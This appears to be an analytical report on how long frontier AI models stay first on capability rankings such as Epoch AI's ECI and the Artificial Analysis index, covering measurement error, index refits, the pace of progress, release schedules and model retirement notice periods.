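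The autumn rankings come from Artificial Analysis' own announcements. The company put Claude Opus 5.5 first when it launched version 5 of its ranking on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it the next day. By 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The day counts below are calculated from release dates.

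| Model | In first place | Score | Index version | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | from 11 December 2025 | 50 | 4.0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (probably) | from 5 February 2026 | 53 | 4.0 | at most 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (later tied) | from February 2026 | 57 | 4.0 | 54 to 77 |
| GPT-5.5 (probably) | from 23 April 2026 | 60 | 4.0 | at most 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by 31 May 2026 | 61 | 4.0 | unclear |
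| Claude Opus 5.5 | on 27 October 2026 | 58 | 5 | unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | from 28 October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | from 9 November 2026 | at least 61 | 5 | still first on 18 November |

The median of the five leads with a known or maximum length is at most 38 days, somewhat below the ECI's median. Five leads are too few to show a real difference, especially with a gap from June to October. The two rankings disagree most clearly in the table about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was first or joint first on this index for about two months but never led the ECI.

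The gap is hard to fill because Artificial Analysis changed the index at least four times between June and October, mainly to keep ahead of saturation. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided the frontier was moving too fast to keep waiting.

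Each version change alters the scores and sometimes the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and 30 on the version in use in September. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed Google's new model and GPT-6 Astra at 53 each. Four weeks later, on version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. Raschka, who republishes the scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect the choice of tests as well as the models. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

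Private tests also reduce the risk that models saw a benchmark's questions during training. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) removed benchmarks flagged for such contamination from a capability scale. The order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. This suggests that contamination doesn't distort the overall ranking, but the top two models could still have swapped places, which would be enough to end a lead.

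### Why Gemini 4 Carbon led one ranking and not the other

*Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, at first only to selected cyber defenders. The model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra kept the record until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

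Much of the difference comes from what the two indices measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon came first on four of the nine tests, and those four carry 45% of the weight. It did not lead in coding or knowledge work.

One component, which makes up 5% of the index, may have decided the result. It measures how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Carbon's rate of such errors was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the component is 100 minus the error rate, it gave Carbon an advantage of 0.05 × 39, or about two points. Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point and GPT-6 Astra by two. On that assumption, Carbon would have scored about 57 with an error rate of 50% and finished behind Opus 5.5.

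The ECI has no fixed allowance for this kind of caution, and it suits GPT-6 Astra's strengths better than the Artificial Analysis index does. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on a mathematics-only version of the ECI, and 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The Artificial Analysis index has categories for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, but none for mathematics. The index placed Opus 5.5 above GPT-6 Astra even before Carbon arrived.

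Access may be the other part of the explanation. Artificial Analysis tests some models before the public can use them and includes them in its ranking. Epoch AI needs at least four usable benchmark scores for each model, which are harder to gather when few people have access. It is unclear whether Epoch AI had scored Carbon by 9 November, so GPT-6 Astra may have kept its record either because Carbon scored lower or because Carbon had no score.

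If the Artificial Analysis index counted only models that anyone could use, Opus 5.5 would have stayed first until 9 November, and the shortest lead in the table would disappear. Either treatment of Carbon is defensible. Including restricted-access models makes sense when the aim is to identify the most capable model known to exist, but a one-point lead under one choice of index weights is weak evidence that Carbon was that model.

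### Why mixed lists show too many changes

Popular accounts of the AI race often switch between rankings when they report a new "number one". This makes leads look shorter, because a model can count as the new leader by coming first on any one of several lists. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, six different models led at least one of its nine tests. Someone who counted each of those results as a change of leader could have reported several new leaders in one day.

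Combining rankings makes leads look shorter, even if models improve no faster. Between GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025 and the end of May 2026, first place changed three times on the ECI (once every 57 days) and, as far as the record shows, four times on the Artificial Analysis index (once every 43 days). A combined list would have five changes, or one every 34 days. It would have five rather than seven because GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and GPT-5.5 led both rankings in its standard or Pro version. Adding more rankings would shorten the interval further.

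Leads can instead look longer on a single test. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists ten successive record holders on WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in the ECI, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is nine changes in 32 months, or one about every three and a half months. The ECI had 14 changes between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and February 2026, or one about every two and a half months. Some leading models may never have been tested on WeirdML, and others may have improved mainly at things it doesn't measure.

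## How much better must a successor be before the old model is clearly outclassed?

In the spring of 2025, a new leader on the ECI had to score about three points higher than the old one before their 90% intervals stopped overlapping. In the summer of 2026, it had to score about six points higher. Most new leaders beat the previous record by only about two points, so first place usually changes several times before an old leader is clearly outclassed. That takes about four months, compared with seven weeks for a leader to be overtaken.

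### Most new records are small

From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose 36 points in 16 steps, an average of 2.2 points a step. Together, the steps to o1-mini and o1 account for more than a third of the rise. Both were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other 14 steps averaged 1.7 points, and three of them were smaller than one point.

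The measurement error is larger than most of these steps. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% intervals of the leaders since o1-mini are between 2.8 and 6.4 points wide.

Even a large step can leave the new leader's interval overlapping the old one's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, the largest step since o1, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) presented the GPT-5.5 models as "a new class of intelligence for real work". But GPT-5.4 Pro's interval extends to 161.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro's starts at 159.0. Only 2 of the 16 steps, the ones to o1-mini and o1, left no overlap between the two leaders' intervals.

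### What a refit can change

If several new models do badly on a benchmark, a refit may raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which gives more credit to older models that did well on it. Three versions of the data show how this affected the two leading models of mid-2026.

| Version of the data | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late spring 2026 | 159.35 | not yet released | |
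| July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 | GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.29 |
| September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5, by 0.77 |

The spring score comes from Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose 2.4 points between spring and September, slightly more than the average gain from one leading model to the next, although the model had not changed.

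The September data are only weak evidence that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro. The two intervals are nearly the same, at 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 61% chance that Fable 5 is the better model.

Refits can also add a leader to the list. In the September data, GPT-5.1 is 0.7 points behind GPT-5 Pro and never leads. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, which uses a later version of the index, ranks the model first at its release on 13 November 2025. In that version, GPT-5 Pro leads for 37 days instead of 42, and GPT-5.1 leads for the five days before Gemini 3 Pro comes out.

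Some revisions are larger. In October 2025, Epoch AI said a gap of around seven points was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. By September 2026, the gap between those two models was only 2.9 points. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so o3's score must have risen by about four points. A two-point lead in the newest data could therefore be quite different a year later.

### A stricter count of leads

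Under a stricter count, a model keeps its lead until a newer model clearly outclasses it, meaning that the newer model's interval lies entirely above the leader's. The newer model then becomes the leader under the same rule. This table shows the results for the September data.

| Leader | Upper end of its interval | Clearly outclassed by | Lower end of the newer model's interval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
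| GPT-4 | 130.1 | o1-mini | 133.0 | 548 |
| o1-mini | 138.0 | o1 | 140.9 | 96 |
| o1 | 143.7 | o3 | 145.3 | 120 |
| o3 | 148.5 | GPT-5 | 150.0 (fixed) | 113 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (fixed) | Gemini 3 Pro | 151.3 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.1 | 107 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 161.2 | none by 1 September 2026 | | more than 180 |

Six models since GPT-4 count as leaders under this rule, compared with 17 on the simple count up to Fable 5. The five completed leads after GPT-4's all lasted between 96 and 120 days, with a median of 107.

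The table leaves out models such as GPT-4o, which took first place without clearly outclassing the leader before it. A second calculation includes them by measuring the time from each model's release until any newer model clearly outclassed it. For the 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median is 117 days, compared with 48 days until a newer model overtook them by any margin.

The shortest time was 65 days, for GPT-5 Pro. Three of the 16 had not been clearly outclassed by 1 September, including GPT-5.3 Codex, which was then 208 days old. All three had already lasted longer than the median, so their final times cannot change it.

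Later scores suggest GPT-5.4 Pro's strict lead ended soon afterwards. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and scored 166. If its interval extends about three points below its score, as Fable 5's does, it clearly outclassed GPT-5.4 Pro after 182 days.

GPT-6 Astra may still lead on the strict count. In November its revised score was 169 and Claude Fable 5.2's was 174, so their intervals would overlap if both were as wide as Fable 5's. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 and would not change this. If GPT-6 Astra does still lead, it had led for 93 days on the strict count by 5 December, although it lost first place on the simple count after 67.

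### Why the stricter rule is cautious

Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence that one model is better. Suppose each score has a margin of error of three points either way. The rule then requires a gap of six points. But for the old model to be just as good at that distance, its score would have to be far too low and the new model's far too high, by six points in total. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins:

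margin for the difference = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A gap of 4.2 points would therefore be enough to pass a common statistical test, which two equally good models would pass by luck 5% of the time. Two such models would produce a gap of six points or more only about 1% of the time.

Applying this 5% test to the September data leaves every lead in the table unchanged, but two models narrowly miss the threshold. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.16 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, when the test required 3.21. Fable 5 scored 3.9 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, when the test required 4.1. The choice of test probably does matter for GPT-6 Astra, because with the same assumed intervals, Fable 5.2's five-point advantage passes the 5% test but fails the stricter rule.

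Even the 5% test may be too cautious, because the errors in different models' scores are probably not independent. Models are scored on many of the same benchmarks, so misestimating a benchmark's difficulty can move two scores in the same direction without changing the gap between them much. If GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro share even a little of their error, Codex passes the test, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead falls from 107 days to 79.

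Epoch AI used a method that allows for shared errors when it measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark scores, refitted the index to each sample, and compared an open-weight model with an earlier leader within each refit, where much of the shared error cancels out. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. Allowing for measurement error in this way put the best open-weight models four months behind on average, compared with six months when Epoch AI required a higher score.

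### How the two fixed scores affect the count

The capabilities of the two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are as hard to measure as any other model's, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals. According to Epoch AI's methodology, each interval describes a model's position relative to these two.

This makes the stricter rule less cautious whenever one of the two fixed models is involved. Gemini 3 Pro's interval of 151.3 to 155.1 already includes the uncertainty about its distance from GPT-5, so adding a second margin for GPT-5 would count some of the error twice, as comparisons between two other models do. Because GPT-5's score is fixed, the leads of o3 and GPT-5 are shorter than they would be if Epoch AI had fixed a different model. If GPT-5 had an interval that overlapped o3's, o3 would have kept its strict lead until GPT-5 Pro came out in October 2025, for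 174 days in total.

The other fixed score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, is just below the top of GPT-4's interval, 130.06. If it had been above the interval, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 464 days instead of 548.

Fixing two scores also helps explain why the newest models have such wide intervals. Uncertainty about the size of a point adds more error to a score of 162 than to one of 151, because 162 is further from both fixed scores. Much of this error would be common to all the models near the top, so it would have little effect on comparisons between them.

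The width of the intervals also depends on the version of the index. In Epoch AI's July data, the top models' intervals were about twice as wide as in the September data, and even GPT-5 had one, from 147.3 to 156.3. With the July intervals, no model clearly outclassed o1 until Gemini 3 Pro, 336 days after o1's release. With the September intervals, it took 120 days. The September data are the better guide, but the strict leads depend on how Epoch AI estimates its error as well as on how fast models improve.

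### Turning points into months

Since September 2024, the ECI record has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing a gap by that rate shows how long it would take a model that is level with the frontier today to fall that far behind:

months = 12 × gap in points / 14

| Gap | Time to fall that far behind |
|---|---|
| 2.2 points (an average step) | 1.9 months |
| 5 points | 4.3 months |
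| 6.4 points (no overlap between two intervals as wide as Fable 5's) | 5.5 months |
| 8 points | 6.9 months |

The release record fits these estimates well. For the 11 leaders from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro, the median wait for a model at least five points better was 133 days, or 4.4 months. Individual waits ranged from 77 days for GPT-5.3 Codex to 233 for o1. Later models beat all eight leaders from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro by at least eight points, after a median wait of about seven and a half months.

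Converting points to months is less reliable for a particular model on a particular date, because the record moves in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with a score of 174, about six points above Epoch AI's trend line. A model on the trend line was therefore behind the leader by about five months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record in mid-November was 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 scored near the top of that range.

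ECI points may not all represent the same amount of progress. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, expresses doubt that anyone has found a capability scale with equal intervals, like those of degrees Celsius. This matters less for converting points into months, which depends only on how quickly recent models gained points, than for using the same rate to predict scores far above today's.

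### What an eight-point gap means in practice

Epoch AI compares an eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. In the September data, GPT-5.5 is 8.7 points ahead of GPT-5. Eight points was also the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models from January to May 2026.

On some difficult tasks, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is very large. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a solver can work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. GPT-5's scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. GPT-5.5's come from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) for ARC-AGI-2 and from The Decoder for FrontierMath.

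| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 85% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 22% | about 75% |

GPT-5 failed most of these problems and GPT-5.5 solved most of them, so anyone using GPT-5 for this kind of work would have had good reason to switch.

The gap is much smaller on easier benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, and the highest score Epoch AI lists is 97%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, GPT-5 scored 74% and the best model scored 83%. A user whose work resembles these tests might hardly notice the improvement in a newer model.

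Scores on the two tasks in the table also rise unusually fast as models improve. By the ECI formula, an eight-point ECI gain raises a score of 50% to 84% on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, but only to about 65% on WeirdML. Both improvements are large, but smaller than going from 10% to 85%.

A single benchmark can also show a large difference between models that are nearly equal overall. GPT-5 Pro is 0.3 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, but it scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2 against GPT-5's 10%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored 20% against GPT-5's 22%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. A gap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has been outclassed overall.

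### A second conversion, using task length

METR's time horizon is another way to express the same gap. If it still doubles with about every five ECI points, as it did when the index began, a gain of 14 points a year would double it about every 4.3 months.

An earlier comparison supports the five-point rule. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which is about 4.6 doublings. The two models are 23.8 ECI points apart, so each doubling corresponds to about 5.1 points.

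More recent measurements suggest faster growth. Epoch AI now lists a horizon of 3 hours and 23 minutes for GPT-5, well above METR's original figure. Claude Opus 4.6, released 182 days later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At that rate, the horizon doubled every 3.3 months, and each doubling came with a gain of only 2.7 ECI points. This estimate is very rough, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from six weeks to nine months.

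If the best time horizon doubles every 3.3 to 4.3 months, a model that matches it today will have about half the best horizon after one doubling. After seven months, when the model would be about eight ECI points behind, its horizon would be between a quarter and a third of the leader's. If the older model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the leader would have the same success rate on tasks that take three or four working days.

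## What sets the length of a lead, and is it getting shorter?

The average length of a lead depends on how far each new leader raises the record and how fast the record is rising. Suppose the record rises by S points over T years, in N steps. The average lead is then T/N, the average step is S/N and the yearly gain is S/T. Dividing the average step by the yearly gain cancels out S and leaves T/N:

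average lead = average step / yearly gain

Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the ECI record rose 36.0 points in 16 steps over 831 days, an average of 2.25 points per step and 15.8 points per year. Dividing the average step by the yearly rate gives 0.142 years, or 52 days, which is the mean length of the 16 leads in that period.

The two figures have to match, because the formula is only arithmetic. It is useful because it shows that the mean lead can get shorter only if progress speeds up or new leaders improve on the record by less. If the speed of progress and the size of those improvements both double, the mean lead stays the same length. The formula does not cover the median, which has to be checked separately.

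The length of a lead also doesn't depend on how the index spaces its points, because only the order of the scores determines which model is in first place. Uneven spacing, which *General capability* warns about, could distort an estimate of how much progress has sped up, but not a count of days in first place.

### Have leads been shrinking?

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes an industry whose leaders are overtaken every few months. The Decoder goes further, saying that no model can hold a lead like GPT-4's any more and that jumps in capability have become "faster but smaller". A simple test of both claims is to split the 16 leads after GPT-4's into two groups of eight. All the figures in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

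| | First eight leads (Claude 3 Opus to o3) | Next eight leads (o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead | 47.5 days | 48 days |
| Mean lead | 58.4 days | 45.5 days |
| Average step | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Yearly gain | 16.4 points | 15.0 points |

The typical lead did not shrink. The mean fell by 22%, but only because the first eight leads include three of more than 80 days and the last eight include none. If the order were random, all three would fall in the first eight about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that leads are getting shorter.

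The average step became smaller, as The Decoder says, but progress slowed slightly rather than speeding up. The mean lead fell because the steps were smaller, and it would have fallen further if progress had not slowed. The average step shrank only because the first group includes o1-mini and o1, which each raised the record by more than six points. Without them, the first group's average step is 1.4 points, which is smaller than the second group's.

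Leads then became long again, with Claude Fable 5 holding first place for 83 to 86 days and GPT-6 Astra for 67. A straight line fitted to the 16 leads falls by about one day per lead, with a standard error of 1.3 days, which is indistinguishable from no trend. Adding these two leads makes the line flat, if Fable 5.1's possible lead of one to three days counts as part of Fable 5's.

### What changes if the count starts with GPT-4

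The same calculation gives a very different answer when it includes GPT-4. A line fitted to the 17 leads from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro falls by about seven days per lead. Nearly all of that slope comes from the drop between GPT-4's lead of 352 days and the next lead of 40 days, so it doesn't show a steady decline.

GPT-4's lead was long partly because the model started so far ahead. In a version of the index that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021 by relaxing its usual data requirements, GPT-4 scores 7.2 points higher than the previous leader, GPT-3.5. The record was rising by about 8.3 points a year at the time, so GPT-4 began with a head start of about ten months.

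In the September 2026 data, no other developer came within five points of GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4 didn't set a new record either.

A year at the top may not have been unusual in that period. The extended data give GPT-3.5 a date of 15 March 2022, which would mean it led for 364 days, slightly longer than GPT-4. This conflicts with Epoch AI's later judgement that earlier models probably did not lead for so long. The data are too poor to settle the matter, because the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, and OpenAI updated the model during 2022, so the score may be for a later version than the one dated March. If GPT-3.5 did lead for a year, leads became much shorter once, in early 2024, and have stayed about the same length since.

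### Faster progress, but not shorter leads

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a good test of whether faster progress shortens leads. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. There was also a one-off jump, with the reasoning line already 4.7 points above the other on the day OpenAI released o1-mini. Models without reasoning had been taking about nine months to gain that much.

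Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this break more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared their predictions with later results. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best fit was two separate lines, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. However, it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

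The three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less.

The size of the acceleration depends on the starting point, as it does for leads. Including GPT-4's year at the frontier lowers the earlier rate, because the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These estimates all use the ECI.

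| Start of the earlier period | Gain per year before | Gain per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (Epoch AI) | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| December 2021 (Epoch AI) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (calculated here, models without reasoning) | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |

The estimate in the second row uses a line with one bend, which fits best when the bend falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one. Progress very probably sped up, but the familiar claim that its rate "more than doubled" is less certain.

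The acceleration, whatever its size, did not shorten leads. The four leads between GPT-4's and o1-mini's lasted 49 days on average, and the 12 from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro lasted 53. Instead, new leaders raised the record by more. Claude 3 Opus's three successors raised it by an average of 1.2 points each, and the 12 models that followed o1-mini by 2.2. Reasoning models made leads longer at first, because o1-mini and o1 started so far ahead of everything else.

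Leaving reasoning models out of the record also shows that first place would have changed hands about as often without them, but with less improvement each time. The last leader would have been GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The eight leads between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5 would have lasted a median of 39 days, with each new leader scoring an average of 1.4 points more than the previous one.

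### Rivals and release schedules

More developers near the top should mean more chances to overtake the leader. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. The index's top three models came from three developers and were within three points of one another.

None of those launches took first place on the ECI, and Fable 5 held the longest lead in more than a year. The next table compares the five longest leads with the three shortest up to August 2026. The last column, calculated from the September data, shows how many other developers had released a model within five points of the leader by the time its lead ended.

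| Leader | Days in first place | Other developers within five points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 0 |
| o1 | 98 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 96 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83 to 86 | 1 (by 13 August) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 3 |

GPT-4's lack of close rivals helps explain why it led for a year. For other models, the number of close rivals is a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had five, the most in the table, and still led for 84 days. The five-point limit for counting a rival as close is also arbitrary, and moving it slightly would change several of the counts. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was 5.2 points behind Fable 5.

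Frequent releases don't necessarily shorten leads either, because most new models don't set a record. Artificial Analysis described Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the Artificial Analysis index for 12 days, but none is known to have led the ECI.

OpenAI's release schedule matters most because OpenAI has produced most of the leaders. Between April 2024 and June 2025, it went a median of 96 days between record-setting models, and once went 122 days. From June 2025 to April 2026, the median was 57 days and the longest gap was 65. No model could lead for more than 65 days while OpenAI was breaking the record at least that often, which explains why the long leads disappeared.

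Long leads returned when an OpenAI release failed to set a record. After GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI did not set another record until GPT-6 Astra, 133 days later. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in between, on 9 July, but that model scored 1.4 points below Fable 5. If it had scored 1.5 points higher, Fable 5's lead would have ended after 30 days, and the evidence that leads are shrinking would look much stronger. The length of the longest leads therefore depends heavily on whether one company's next model scores just above or just below the record.

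More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. A developer that splits a six-point improvement into three two-point releases creates two extra leaders, even though it reaches the same score on the same date. For this reason, Epoch AI repeated its test for acceleration on data that joins the records with sloping lines and weights every day equally, and its main conclusions held.

### Computing power and AI help with research

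Developers have needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep progressing at a steady pace. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this money pays for serving customers rather than research.

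Since the reasoning break, the ECI record has risen in a roughly straight line while spending has multiplied. If that relationship holds, a developer has to keep multiplying its spending to gain the same number of points each year. Leads would then lengthen if spending stayed level, unless developers released models with smaller gains.

AI help with research could have the opposite effect, by getting more progress out of the same computing power. There are signs of such help in software. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. It is harder to show that AI help has made models improve faster. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding models became good enough to help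 researchers much, so AI help can't have caused the acceleration. Popst suspects instead that developers were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low base, in which case the faster pace may be temporary.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor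 in recent gains.

Both accounts can be true. AI may now do much of the work behind each improvement while improvements become harder to find, which would leave the overall rate of progress unchanged. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts, when Google released three more models. But the October report is better evidence on whether progress had sped up by then, because it is based on a measured trend, while the November remark is an executive's opinion about causes.

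Ho and colleagues note that their statistical method, the basis of the ECI, can detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated research might bring. The latest scores show a hint of one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points more than Fable 5 scored in the September data. The two models were released 153 days apart, so the rate is about 27 points a year.

Some of that gain probably comes from changes to the index. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points between September and November without any change to the model, and on 4 November Epoch AI published a new statistical method for calculating the scores. Subtracting three points lowers the rate to about 20 points a year, which is still above the trend. Fable 5.2 is also only one model, and its score is at the upper limit of the 90% range that Epoch AI's existing trend predicted. If the trend has not changed, its central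 line won't reach 174 until about mid-April 2027. In that case, a long wait for a clearly higher score would not be surprising, but several new records in quick succession would be good evidence that progress has sped up.

### Three extrapolations

The formula calculates an average lead from an assumed rate of progress and a step size. The three cases below are this report's own calculations, not forecasts. They start from Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, so the first gives a slightly longer lead than the observed 52 days.

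The fastest case uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. In an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt considered what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. Greenblatt's median guess was that progress would be about 20 times as fast for a few months or years, but he was very uncertain. In the 25th-percentile case, progress would barely speed up, because even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

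| Extrapolation | Points per year | Average lead with steps of 2.25 points | Average lead with steps of 8 points | Step size if leads stay at 59 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 14 | 59 days | 209 days | 2.25 points |
| Doubled rate | 28 | 29 days | 104 days | 4.5 points |
| Greenblatt's median, 20 times the present rate | 280 | 3 days | 10 days | 45 points |

At 20 times the present rate of progress, leads would last about three days only if developers kept releasing a new leader for every 2.25-point gain, which would mean more than 120 record-setting releases a year. If they kept today's release schedule, leads would still last 59 days, but each new leader would beat the last by 45 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.

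There is little reason so far to expect steps to stay the same size, since steps grew and leads did not shorten when reasoning models sped up progress. Testing and launching a model also take time. Greenblatt also expects that a company with automated research would use most of its chips for that research and leave few for customers, which would give it less reason to release each improvement. Leads on a public ranking could then stay at a month or two, or even lengthen, while the company's internal models improved much faster.

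The 20-fold case also assumes that research progress converts directly into ECI points. ECI scores have never risen at anything close to that speed, and the index's existing benchmarks would saturate within weeks. Epoch AI might then be unable to tell which model was in the lead, even if a new one took over every three days.

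## When do developers withdraw models, and what is left running afterwards?

Developers typically keep a model available for another 17 months after it loses first place on the ECI. This figure is based on the 14 models that have an end date on their developer's API, out of the 17 that led the ECI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The median model in this group is available for about 19 months, with about 10% of that time in first place.

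The end date applies only to the developer's own API. A cloud company may serve the same model for longer, and the weights usually still exist after both services end.

### How much notice developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as versions built for chat or programming, get at least three months, and previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

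The notice OpenAI gives doesn't always match the rule. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Three months' notice is less than the rule requires for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period on its page. GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised variant, got six months' notice when the rule required three.

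Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, one year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired on its first anniversary, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in late November 2026, more than a month after its earliest date. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus's retirement 189 days ahead, but its four notices for Opus and Sonnet models in 2026 each gave between 60 and 62 days.

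Claude Fable 5.1's earliest retirement date is 1 September 2027, which implies that it was released on 1 September 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 led the ECI for 84 days.

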